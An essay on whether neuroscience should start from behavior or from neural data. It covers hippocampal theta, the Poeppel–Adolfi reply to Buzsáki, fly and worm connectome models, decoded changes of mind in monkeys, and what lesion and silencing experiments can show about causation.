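Later work has also made the division look less general. Dunn, Town and colleagues (2022), in *Behaviourally modulated hippocampal theta oscillations in the ferret*, trained three rats and three ferrets on a task that separated movement from attention. Each animal held its nose at a central spout for about three seconds, waiting for a flash or a burst of noise, then ran to its source for a reward. In the rats, theta was strong during the run and mostly gave way to irregular activity when they stood still. In the ferrets, theta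 continued while they stood still, and in one layer of the hippocampus it was stronger at the reward spout than during the run. It was weaker during the attentive wait.

None of the three accounts predicts these results. The ferrets had theta without moving, had less of it when they most needed to pay attention, and had plenty while drinking, a standard example of consummatory behavior. Buzsáki could reply that the pattern was much the same on trials when the ferret chose wrongly and got no water, so it may have more to do with expecting a reward than with consuming it. But that reply would be hard to distinguish from the claim that the animal was planning to move.

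The ferret results may also help explain the original dispute. Dunn and colleagues pointed out that cats, which are more closely related to ferrets than to rats, also have abundant theta when still, and that in cats it correlates with visual attention. Grastyán and Vanderwolf may each have been roughly right about the animal they studied. Part of the dispute, which Buzsáki treated as a failure of vocabulary, may have been a difference between species that researchers can describe with ordinary words like "still" and "moving".

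Another result from the same experiments fits Buzsáki's view better. Atropine, a drug that blocks one of the brain's chemical signals, abolished theta in still ferrets and left it intact in moving ones. Researchers had already used atropine to distinguish two types of theta in rats, and *The Role of the Medial Septum—Associated Networks in Controlling Locomotion* (2021) reviewed evidence that different inputs drive them. This distinction comes from the brain and owes little to James's list. But it also splits "theta", the brain pattern that was supposed to be the firm starting point. In Brain Inspired's debate, David Poeppel raised a general version of this worry when he asked why anyone should trust neuroscience's parts list more than psychology's. He said that even the neuron might turn out to be the wrong unit.

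What theta accompanies in stationary animals is still "largely unresolved", according to Sartorato, Zouridis and colleagues (2026) in *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility*. They trained mice to run on a treadmill and used a brake to stop it at random places. While the mice were still, theta came in short bursts. It was faster and stronger when the mice moved their whiskers for longer, which went along with wider pupils, a sign of arousal. But the length of the whisker movements accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in theta's frequency and 13 percent of the variation in its relative strength. Sartorato and colleagues speculate that arousal may be the main driver of theta in stationary animals. Even so, this is a better hypothesis than planning was, because careful measurement of pupils and whiskers makes it possible to look for an unaroused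 mouse with strong theta, which would count against it.

### Poeppel and Adolfi's reply

Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, and Federico Adolfi published a reply alongside Buzsáki's essay. They agreed with him that a lot of brain imaging had been poor and that researchers often mistook finding a location for finding an explanation. But they thought his criticism was misdirected, because cognitive scientists now refine everyday concepts such as greed and volition. They borrowed the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the manifest image, the world as people ordinarily describe it, and the scientific image, the world as worked-out theories describe it.

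Poeppel and Adolfi used spoken language as their example. Researchers look for brain responses to syllables, or to distinctive features such as the vibration of the vocal cords that makes a *b* different from a *p*, rather than for "language" itself. Evidence for these units comes from comparing languages, from how children learn to speak and from the effects of brain injury, as well as from recordings. Researchers still have to match this list of units to a list from neurobiology, and either list may have to change. Poeppel and Adolfi compared this to physics and chemistry about a century ago, when physicists had to revise their concepts before the two sciences fitted together.

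This is a good answer for language, where the parts have unusually strong support, but it is less convincing for attention. In a question sent to the podcast, Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, cited an estimate that about 80 percent of the psychological terms used today already existed in 1800. He said psychologists have subdivided them but kept the general scheme. *Attention* (2022), which sorts the many meanings of that word, considered dropping the umbrella term and using only the specific ones. It then suggested that "attention" may be like "shopping" in economics, a broad word that is still useful. That seems right, but "shopping" is useful even though nobody expects the activities it covers, from wholesale buying to browsing online, to share one mechanism.

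Poeppel and Adolfi also contrasted two questions. One is "What is a mechanism for X?", where X might be the barn owl's ability to locate sounds. The other is "What is Y a mechanism for?", where Y might be the delay lines in the owl's brainstem. They shared the 2017 paper's doubt that anyone would have described the delay lines so exactly without already suspecting that timing mattered. This doubt applies less to projects such as the worm connectome, which was mapped without a particular function in mind, although Poeppel and Adolfi thought the map alone had explained little.

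In their view, inside-out research rarely happens in the pure form that Buzsáki recommends. In his book, they repeatedly found a pattern they named the "implementation sandwich": a short preview in psychological terms, then a description of the neurons, then a fuller psychological account.

Their main example was Buzsáki's own work on sharp wave ripples, which are brief, highly synchronized bursts of activity in the hippocampus. *Food intake enhances hippocampal sharp wave-ripples* (2025) explains that ripples interest memory researchers because they replay recent experience. When a rat travels to food, certain hippocampal neurons fire in sequence along the route, and while it eats or rests afterwards, the same neurons repeat the sequence at high speed during ripples. Buzsáki's book describes the physiology of ripples in detail and then interprets them as a way of searching stored experiences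 and predicting what might happen next. Poeppel and Adolfi replied that this interpretation came from ideas about what minds do, not from the timing of ripples.

They were right about that, but the sandwich also fits poorly with the behavior-first claim. Only a preview of the behavior, which can be quite crude, comes before the neural work. The detailed description that Krakauer and his co-authors wanted first comes afterwards.

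Krakauer sent the podcast a challenge for Buzsáki, who had written that people had to imagine tools before they could make them. Krakauer asked him to restate this using only neurons and circuits. Buzsáki did not try, but said he had never meant that scientists could approach the brain without preconceptions, and apologized for giving that impression. He thought researchers always bring ideas with them, and that brain mechanisms should then be the "arbitrators" among those ideas. Poeppel still held that no kind of evidence should outrank the others.

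### Where a hypothesis comes from and what supports it

Poeppel and Adolfi proposed that discoveries happen through abduction, an idea they took from the philosopher Charles Peirce. In abduction, a scientist uses observations and background knowledge to come up with several possible explanations, then chooses the one that best explains the observations. This is closer to what happens in laboratories than the account in Buzsáki's essay, which described science as the rejection of one null hypothesis after another. Abduction also makes clear why scientists never get an explanation from neural data alone.

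But abduction combines discovery (how somebody arrives at a hypothesis) with justification (what gives people reason to believe it), and philosophers of science often keep the two apart. Buzsáki's claim about arbitrators is mostly about justification, while the implementation sandwich is mostly about discovery, so both can be right.

An example from Poeppel's field shows the difference. Speech reaches the ear as a nearly continuous stream, and researchers have known for decades that listeners must cut it into pieces. Meanwhile, physiologists, including Buzsáki, were studying brain rhythms without thinking about language. Poeppel and others needed both lines of work when they proposed that these rhythms do the cutting, with cycles of different lengths marking off syllables and smaller units. On the podcast, Buzsáki said this showed brain research giving language research a firmer basis. Poeppel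 said the rhythms were helpful only because people already knew what problem the listener had to solve.

Support for the idea that brain rhythms divide speech into pieces came from both behavioral and neural research. Poeppel described listening experiments in which a colleague removed the cues that let people divide up speech, and they could no longer understand it. When the colleague added rhythmic markers, they could understand it again. These results support the idea that listeners divide speech into pieces, and they required no neural recordings. Showing that brain rhythms do the dividing, however, requires looking at the brain. Neural evidence should therefore settle some claims but not all.

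Poeppel and Adolfi were also right that every interpretation depends on background knowledge. But that knowledge may have nothing to do with behavior, so it doesn't follow that behavior comes first. Ripples are again an example. *Cognition from the Body-Brain Partnership*, a 2023 review by Buzsáki and David Tingley, describes a study of freely moving rats in which clusters of ripples preceded drops in glucose in the body's tissues. *Exercise enhances hippocampal-cortical ripple interactions in the human brain* (2026) gives the delay as about ten minutes and treats ripples' roles in thought and metabolism as complementary.

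The review considered this finding alongside evidence that people who sleep badly are more likely to develop diabetes. That background knowledge comes from medicine, and a psychologist who broke memory into its components, however skillfully, would have had no reason to measure a rat's glucose. This is about as close as the debate comes to a real answer to "What is Y a mechanism for?", and the answer was not a behavior.

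The glucose result also suggests that De Marco's argument about the meaning of neural findings has a limit, since physiologists can recognize blood sugar control as a function without watching what the animal does. His argument is stronger for functions like learning, which scientists identify by changes in behavior.

By the end of the exchange, the two positions were fairly close. Poeppel and Adolfi wrote that it would be "factually incorrect" to say the inside-out approach does not work, and objected only to versions said to be independent of psychology. Buzsáki, in his 2020 introduction to the old essay, accepted that new recording methods cannot rescue the field without theory. His doubt about the inherited vocabulary survived the exchange, but not his more radical hope that brain research could produce a vocabulary free of inherited ideas.

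### Do psychological categories need to change?

Buzsáki said on the podcast that he thinks memory, planning and imagination may be one thing, although textbooks treat them in separate chapters. Brain imaging and hippocampal recordings suggest that they use the same structures and perhaps the same mechanisms. He would also replace the concept of attention with gain, which is how strongly neurons respond to a given input. He regards it as an internal version of what happens in the brain when an animal runs faster.

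The first proposal is too hasty, because different functions can share the same machinery. In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, all three games used the same circuits for addition. Remembering where you parked and planning where to park may use the same cells, but only the memory would be false if the car was never there. Merging the two categories would lose a distinction that matters for explaining what people do. The second proposal is more promising because researchers can measure gain, though gain may cover only part of what people mean by attention.

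Others go further than Buzsáki. Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, called terms such as perception, emotion and memory "epistemically sterile", arguing that vertebrate brains mix signals across all of these categories. They recommended studying large circuits together with complex natural behavior, rather than starting from the brain alone. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, proposed taking the categories from evolution. He begins with simple feedback control, in which an animal acts on the world and responds to the result, and adds functions in the order in which vertebrates acquired them.

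None of these schemes has replaced the old one. *Language and/or memory* (2025) attributes this partly to the many-to-many mapping between brain areas and functions. When a psychological category does not match the brain, a researcher can conclude that the category is wrong, that the division of the brain into areas is wrong, or that no simple match exists.

Behavioral evidence can sometimes show whether a category of behavior corresponds to a single process. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, discuss visual illusions, which researchers traditionally group by whether they distort size, contrast, orientation or texture. If a single process produced all the size illusions, people who were easily fooled by one should be easily fooled by the others. The correlations were weak, so the category probably does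 not correspond to any one process. Other researchers had reported that people with a smaller primary visual cortex saw stronger size illusions, but the finding did not replicate. They may have been looking for the neural basis of a single process that does not exist, which they could have discovered by testing people on several illusions.

This is a good argument for studying behavior first, but careful behavioral work doesn't guarantee categories that match the brain either. Psychologists derived the "Big Five" personality traits statistically from data on thousands of people, and Ozkirli and colleagues note that these traits do not map reliably onto brain structure. They compare this to the classification of whales, which biologists once grouped with fish because both live in water and now group with mammals because of their ancestry. Someone who wants to explain how animals swim may still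 have good reason to study whales alongside fish.

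## Have recordings and wiring diagrams predicted behavior nobody had described?

Brain recordings are useful when they help classify a known behavior, but it would be more impressive if neural data revealed a behavior nobody had noticed. In his reply to the 2017 critique, Yuste argued that the missing knowledge is about whole circuits, which gives some reason to expect such discoveries. He told The Atlantic that better tools would capture emergent properties, and that programs such as the BRAIN Initiative were therefore working against reductionism.

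Krakauer thought this repeated the old mistake at the level of circuits. He expected circuits to have interesting emergent properties of their own, but he called it a fallacy to think that finding them brings scientists closer to the whole animal, or that understanding "will automatically ensue".

A fairer test is whether circuit data have led anyone to a new fact about behavior. The prediction would have to come from neural data, and someone would have to confirm it by watching the animal, because agreement between recordings is not evidence about behavior. It also matters how much researchers already knew about the behavior, because Krakauer can cite a prediction that depends on decades of behavioral research as support for putting behavior first.

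### A model of the fly brain

The fruit fly provides the best evidence for Yuste. The FlyWire connectome of the adult fly's central brain contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a simulation. Each simulated neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires if its voltage reaches −45. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, depending on which chemical it probably releases. The number of synapses determines the size of the effect. Two equations describe each neuron:

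dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T and dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the voltage, v₀ is its resting value and g is the input from other neurons. The voltage returns to rest over about T = 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. Each incoming spike adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every synapse it arrives through. A spike that arrives through 100 synapses adds 27.5 millivolts, but the input fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 the neuron needs to fire. Two such spikes close together would be enough. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse was the model's only free parameter, and the other values came from earlier research.

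A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulation, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then simulated the activation of 106 types of cell in the brain's feeding region, and used light to activate the same types in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of these made flies extend the proboscis, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95 percent of the time, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87 percent of the time, because few cell types have any effect. It is more telling that the model found 10 of the 14 effective types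 with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions they tested, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent excluding this screen.

Most of these predictions were about which neurons take part in a behavior that biologists already knew well, but two went further. One concerned taste neurons named Ir94e after a receptor they carry. These neurons respond to weak salt, and earlier research had suggested that they attract flies to it, but nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. In the model they inhibited MN9, and when researchers activated them with light in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often towards a weak sugar solution. The model also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would block the response to strong sugar and that Ir94e neurons would not.

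The other concerned water. Biologists had linked only water-sensing neurons to a fly's extension of its proboscis towards water. In the model, the sugar and water pathways shared many neurons and reinforced each other, so Shiu and colleagues silenced the sugar-sensing neurons in real flies. Those flies were less likely to extend the proboscis towards plain water.

These are new facts about behavior that came from neural data, and the experimenters confirmed them by watching flies. But the model could make these predictions only because earlier researchers had found which neurons detect sugar and what MN9 does. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because they could check the model against many earlier experiments. Krakauer could add that switching on neurons with light is not part of a fly's natural life. Biologists still do not know exactly what the Ir94e neurons detect. These neurons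 respond to male genitals as well as salt, so their effect on the proboscis may not be related to food.

The model failed to predict that cells called Usnea strongly affect feeding. When experimenters disrupted a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, which are small signaling proteins, flies behaved as if the cells were silent. Usnea probably communicates through these peptides, which the model leaves out. The model also handles inhibition poorly, because its neurons are silent until something excites them. In a real brain, a cell can start a movement by inhibiting another cell that was holding the movement back. In the model, inhibiting that second cell does nothing if it is already silent.

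As a second test, Shiu and colleagues simulated the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and imaging of live flies confirmed it. The synapse counts are too similar to suggest this difference. However, both groups can make a fly groom, so the model predicted the route a signal takes rather than what the fly does.

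### Hypotheses from patterns in the wiring

Krakauer doubts that patterns in the wiring can suggest hypotheses by themselves. *Connectomes*, a review of research on flies by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), describes several cases in which the patterns did.

One example involves two types of visual cell in flies, LC10a and LC10c, which carry information about objects the size of another fly. The connectome showed that a third group of cells, called TuTuA, comes in two subtypes. The first receives input from LC10a and inhibits LC10c, and the second does the reverse. Researchers suspected that this wiring forms a toggle switch, with the more active visual pathway shutting down the other. TuTuA cells are also connected to neurons that control aggression, so the researchers predicted that an aggressive state would change the setting of the switch. Later experiments found that aggression triggered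 by light depended on the switch. The researchers already knew that flies fight and which neurons make them do it, but the idea that aggression works by changing which visual pathway dominates came from the wiring.

Another case involves the Dm3 cells in the fly's visual system, which anatomists had divided into two subtypes. The connectome revealed a third, and showed that the fibers of each subtype line up with one axis of the compound eye's hexagonal grid. From this arrangement and the cells' connections, a researcher predicted a circuit for detecting shapes and edges, and recordings from live flies later supported the prediction. In 2020 Poeppel and Adolfi had written that inferring a function directly from a wiring diagram "remains, at best, aspirational". That is no longer true for this part of the fly's visual system. But the recordings don't show which behavior the circuit serves,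 because a fly might use information about edges in many ways.

LT52 is a type of fly cell that nobody had identified before the connectome. It responds more to the fly's own movements than to what the fly sees, and it could inhibit cells that make the fly steer towards small moving objects. Kyllmann and Keesey report a proposal, based on these findings, that LT52 keeps a grooming fly from turning towards its own leg. Someone watching flies could easily miss this effect because the fly simply doesn't turn. The proposal still needs a causal test, which might involve silencing LT52 to see whether grooming flies begin to turn towards their legs.

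Sometimes researchers turn to the connectome only after an experiment has revealed the behavior. In *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024) activated neurons in walking flies and found three types that made the flies stop, which they named Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake. Leg tracking showed that Brake locked the joints, while flies stopped by Foxglove could still shift their legs. Sapkal and colleagues then used the connectome model to work out that Foxglove and Bluebell inhibit particular commands to walk. Brake also inhibits such commands, but it stiffens the legs as well. Flies use the first mechanism when they stop to feed and the second when they stop to groom. The distinction between these two ways of standing still came from activating neurons and measuring the legs, though a careful observer might have noticed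 it without doing so.

### The roundworm's connectome

Biologists have had a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* for much longer but have learned less from it. The Simons Foundation (2021) recounts that Sydney Brenner recruited the physicist John White in 1969 to lead the project. One technician sliced and photographed the tissue, and another traced every neuron by hand. The team took 15 years to describe all 302 neurons and published the diagram in a 340-page paper in 1986.

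In a 2012 debate, the New York University neuroscientist Anthony Movshon argued that the worm's wiring diagram had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the animal. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, he said that people had built many elegant experiments on it, but that it "by itself has not explained anything". Poeppel and Adolfi later quoted this remark with approval.

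Researchers who work on the worm disagreed. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University said her colleagues look at the wiring diagram before every experiment and use it to generate hypotheses. In the 1980s, Martin Chalfie used it to predict which neurons make a worm back away from a touch on the head and which make it move forward from a touch on the tail. He confirmed the prediction by destroying those neurons with a laser. But he had set out to explain this response to touch. Movshon and Bargmann can both be right, because Movshon was talking about what the wiring diagram explains on its own.

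Scientific American also credits the connectome with helping Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan discover that the worm, which lives in dark soil, has neurons that respond to light. The article doesn't explain what the wiring contributed. If the wiring suggested that worms react to light before anyone saw one do so, the discovery would be an excellent example of predicting behavior.

A wiring diagram can produce many hypotheses. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2020) describes a simulation that removed every possible pair and trio of neurons from a set of 279, more than 3.6 million combinations. For each one, the researchers calculated how many of the worm's 95 body wall muscles the touch-sensing neurons could still control independently. These calculations predict what signals could make the muscles do, but a worm that could still move in a certain way might never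 do so.

The wiring has revealed so little about behavior partly because it doesn't predict neural activity very well. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording the responses of other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and compared the responses with those of a simulation based on the connectome.

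Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall match was poor. The simulation's R², a standard measure of fit, was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Adjusting the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons can also signal to cells they aren't wired to, by releasing neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. The same connections can also serve different functions at different times. Scientific American describes research by Eve Marder and others on a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. When certain chemicals are present, a neuron may switch from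 the circuit for one stomach rhythm to the circuit for another.

The fly model may have done better because its test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether neurons in short, well-studied pathways would fire at all, while Randi and colleagues asked how strongly neurons throughout the worm's head would respond. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to fail in circuits that rely heavily on signals outside synapses.

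Yuste wanted recordings of activity as well as maps, so these failures don't refute him. Randi and colleagues found that their measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than the wiring did, which supports him to some extent. They also suggested that the neuron AVJ, which researchers had associated with egg-laying and crawling forwards, helps coordinate crawling backwards. But their worms were stuck in place under a microscope, so testing this idea would require worms that can move. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a newer simulation in which neurons for crawling forwards settle at higher activity than neurons for reversing. This indicates a bias towards moving forwards that other researchers had already found.

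### Changes of mind

Recordings can also reveal events that an animal's final choice doesn't show. A person deciding between two restaurants may lean towards one and then the other, but an observer sees only which one they enter.

Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, looked for such reversals in two monkeys. Each monkey watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds, waited for a signal, and then looked at one of two targets to report which way the dots had moved. Electrodes recorded hundreds of neurons and small clusters of neurons at once. A computer program learned to predict the monkey's choice from a tenth of a second of this activity. Its output was a decision variable, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the monkey will choose the first target. A value of 0 means both choices are equally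 likely, 3 means a 95 percent chance of the first target, and −3 means a 95 percent chance of the second. Just before the signal, the program was right on 86 percent of trials, compared with the 56 percent it would have achieved with a typical single electrode signal.

On a minority of trials the decision variable changed sign, as if the monkey had changed its mind. Two findings suggest that these reversals weren't just noise. First, the program predicted choices on short trials correctly 76 percent of the time, even for the shortest delays. The monkeys couldn't tell when the signal would come, so these choices showed what they would probably have chosen if a longer trial had stopped at the same point. Second, the reversals had three properties that the experimenters expected from behavioral studies and theories of decision-making. They happened more often when the motion was weak or moderate,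 usually corrected a mistake, and became rarer as the monkey waited.

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (2021), Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues decoded the activity while the monkey was still deciding. Their system updated the decision variable every 10 milliseconds and could stop the dots when it reached a chosen value, which prompted the monkey to choose immediately. Over 5,876 such trials, the chance of each choice was within 2 percentage points, on average, of what the decision variable predicted. The motion on the screen alone predicted about 73 percent of choices, and adding the decision variable at the moment the dots stopped raised that by more than 10 points.

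Peixoto and colleagues then programmed the system to stop the dots after a reversal. They detected 985 apparent changes of mind in one monkey and 1,727 in the other, with the same three properties as before. Reversals also came earlier when the motion was stronger, which was a new finding.

This is a real but modest discovery. Researchers already knew that animals and people change their minds, and used that knowledge to check whether the reversals were genuine. They also can't directly observe both preferences in a reversal, because asking the monkey for its first preference ends the trial. They infer the first preference from other trials, where the same neural activity went with that choice. In one monkey, this relationship was less exact after a reversal, with an average error of 9.3 percentage points instead of 1.7.

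Recordings add more when the animal is free to choose, because no answer is correct and a reversal can't show up as a corrected mistake. Kaufman and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, trained a decoder on trials where only one target was available and applied it to trials where monkeys could pick either of two. Most choices were quick and steady. In some trials, the neural activity first matched one choice and then the other, and in others it took a while to match either. This neural indecision coincided with indecision in the monkeys' behavior. Scientists had long suspected that wavering and hesitation occur during free choices, but hadn't been able to see them on single trials.

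*Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* (2024) reports that apparent changes of mind were common in one brain region, the anterior dorsal striatum, and rare in another, the frontal orienting fields. Researchers who recorded from only one of these regions might have concluded that rats often reconsider or that they rarely do, depending on the region. Only the rats' behavior could show which region better indicated how often they reconsidered.

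Behavioral experiments without recordings have also uncovered new facts about changes of mind. The usual theory was that people change their minds because they are still processing evidence when they first commit to a choice. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that people also change their minds when no new evidence arrives, mostly on trials where their first response was slow. This suggested a different mechanism, which physiologists can now look for.

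### What kinds of hypothesis can neural data supply?

Neural data have been most useful for identifying the neurons behind a known behavior. Researchers have also used them to predict how known behaviors and senses affect one another, for example that a taste neuron can suppress feeding and that aggression depends on a visual switch. In monkeys, neural data have shown when hidden events happen within a single decision. None of the studies of flies, worms or monkeys started from neural data and found a new kind of behavior comparable to jamming avoidance in electric fish.

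This may be because researchers have to decide in advance what to read from the neurons. Shiu and colleagues monitored MN9, a motor neuron that moves the proboscis, so they could discover new influences on the proboscis but not an unknown courtship display. The monkey experimenters decoded a choice between two targets, so they could not detect the monkeys' thoughts about anything else. In both cases, existing knowledge of behavior determined what kind of result was possible.

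The limit may not last. Kyllmann and Keesey list several new connectomes that cover both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. If someone connected a good simulation of the whole nervous system to a simulated body, it might produce movements that nobody had specified, and biologists could then check whether real flies make them too. Krakauer warned against doing research in that order, but it might well work. Even then, the simulation would not show what a movement is for. Researchers already have a small version of this problem with the Ir94e neurons. They know that activating these neurons makes a fly less willing to eat, but they don't know when or why a fly would need that.

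## What can intervening on neurons show that watching behavior cannot?

The predictions about fly feeding were convincing because Shiu and colleagues tested them by switching neurons on or off in living flies. Defenders of intervention think explanations of behavior generally need this step. Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so even careful observation may leave more than one explanation open. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

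### Two ways to be right 80 percent of the time

Suppose a monkey has to report whether a sound came from the left or the right, and is correct 80 percent of the time. It might judge every sound, but noise in its brain sometimes tips the judgment the wrong way. Or it might locate the sound perfectly on 60 percent of trials and guess on the other 40 percent because it isn't listening. Half the guesses would be right, so it would also score 60 + 20 = 80 percent, and we couldn't tell from the score alone which explanation was correct.

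Someone who puts behavior first would answer that the experiment needs a better task. For example, the experimenter could let the monkey skip a trial for a small, certain reward. Suppose it skips the 40 percent of trials it is least sure about. If it was guessing on those trials, it will now be right every time. A monkey that judges noisily will improve less, because noise sometimes produces seemingly strong evidence for the wrong side. If the noise follows a bell curve, this monkey will be right on about 90 percent of the trials it answers.

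The experimenter could also make the sounds easier to locate. In the same model, doubling the strength of the evidence raises the noisy monkey's score from 80 to about 95 percent. The inattentive monkey stays at 80 percent because it still ignores two sounds in five. Both tests rely on assumptions, since a monkey might not know when it is guessing, and a clearer sound might also get its attention. But together they can do much to distinguish noise from inattention without any electrodes, which fits Niv's claim that a good behavioral experiment can narrow down the possible mechanisms.

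Suppose the tests show that the monkey guesses on 40 percent of trials, and recordings reveal a brain area whose activity matches the monkey's choice whenever the monkey is listening. This area might produce the choice, or it might receive a signal about a choice made elsewhere. More behavioral tests can't settle this, because the monkey behaves the same way in both cases. More recordings might show that the area becomes active before others do, but another area could be driving them all.

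On a random half of the trials in which the monkey is guessing, an experimenter could instead stimulate the neurons that signal "left." If the monkey then chooses left 70 percent of the time rather than 50, those neurons can influence the choice. If nothing changes, the area may only receive a signal about a choice made elsewhere, although a negative result is harder to interpret.

### What makes a finding causal?

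The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known account of the reasoning behind such experiments in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his interventionist account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, under suitable background conditions. The intervention may affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't produce one, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

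Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) argue in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* that the causal claims an experiment can support depend on which variable the experimenter sets at random. They therefore think it is misleading to call recording experiments correlational and stimulation experiments causal, as neuroscientists often do. In one of their examples, an experimenter records from a marmoset's auditory pathway while the marmoset reports the direction of a sound that comes from a random position. This experiment can show that the sound's position causes both the neural activity and the marmoset's answer, but it shows only a correlation between the activity and the answer.

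Stimulation has a similar limit. Suppose an experimenter uses light at random times to activate the neurons that connect area A to area B. This can show that those neurons affect both B and the animal's behavior, but not that B's activity affects the behavior, because the light may have changed the behavior through another area.

By this standard, many behavioral experiments are interventions too. When researchers rotate a cursor to study how people correct their errors, they change what a person sees and observe how the person responds. Defenders of intervention therefore can't claim that behavioral work yields only correlations. Their strongest claim is the narrower one that finding out what particular neurons cause usually requires changing those neurons.

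### Necessity, sufficiency and backup systems

Neuroscientists usually make causal claims about circuits in terms of necessity and sufficiency. *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* (Gomez-Marin, 2017) describes the standard procedure. Experimenters call a circuit necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails when they inhibit the circuit, and sufficient if activating the circuit brings the behavior about. They treat a circuit that passes both tests as the cause of the behavior, and many researchers then regard the behavior as more or less explained.

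The necessity test fails when the brain has a backup. Suppose that either of two parts, A and B, can produce a behavior by itself:

| Parts still working | Behavior occurs, out of 100 trials |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100 |
| B only | 100 |
| A only | 100 |
| Neither | 0 |

If either of two parts, A or B, is enough to produce a behavior, removing both abolishes it but removing only one has no effect. An experimenter who removes A, then restores it before removing B, may therefore conclude that neither part matters. If the behavior instead needs both parts, removing either one abolishes it, and each may seem responsible for all of it. The size of a lesion's effect therefore doesn't measure how much a part contributes to the behavior.

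Partial backup is harder to notice. If A and B each succeed independently on 90 percent of trials, at least one of them succeeds on 99 percent. Removing A lowers the success rate by only 9 points, even though A alone would succeed on 90 percent of trials.

Woodward's definition can still count A as a cause in these cases, since changing A does change the behavior once B is disabled. But the experimenter has to think of disabling B. A group of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million trios, so nobody can try every combination. A sufficiency test can help, because activating A alone may produce the behavior even when removing A changes nothing.

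Eye movements are a real example. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that connect directly to the brainstem circuits for moving the eyes. Stimulating either one makes the eyes move almost at once. An animal that permanently loses one area has trouble moving its eyes only for a while, but losing both causes lasting trouble.

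### When silencing a circuit misleads

Recovery like this makes permanent lesions hard to interpret, because the brain may have reorganized before anyone tests the animal. Temporary silencing avoids this problem by leaving the animal no time to adapt, but Otchy and colleagues (2015) found in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* that this lack of time can itself make the results misleading.

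Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into a part of the motor cortex involved in paw movements. The rats could no longer do the task, so by the usual test this part of the cortex was necessary for it.

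Then Bence Ölveczky, the Harvard neuroscientist who led the research, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection. He destroyed that part completely with a toxin to see what would happen. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it hadn't practiced since the injury, and more rats showed the same result. The team reasoned that a brain can't switch a skill to another circuit without practice, so the rats had probably never needed that part of the cortex for this task. The drug must have disrupted other circuits that they did need.

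Experiments on zebra finches showed how this can happen. A brain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, a region crucial for singing. Finches can sing without Nif, but when the team suddenly silenced it, the birds' songs lost their structure. The silencing had disturbed HVC. Permanent damage to Nif also disturbed HVC at first, but the disturbance faded within days, and the songs recovered over a similar period. HVC apparently needed time to adjust to losing input from Nif.

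*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* gives two possible explanations for such a recovery. The lost area may never have been directly involved in the behavior, or another area may have taken over. In the related distinction that the title refers to, an area has an instructive role if its activity helps determine what the animal does, and a permissive role if it only allows other areas to work normally. A radio station's power supply has a permissive role, because cutting it stops the broadcast but it doesn't determine what the presenter talks about.

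Given the recordings from HVC, a permissive role for Nif is the better explanation. The case in rats is weaker because it depends on the assumption that a skill can't move to another circuit without practice.

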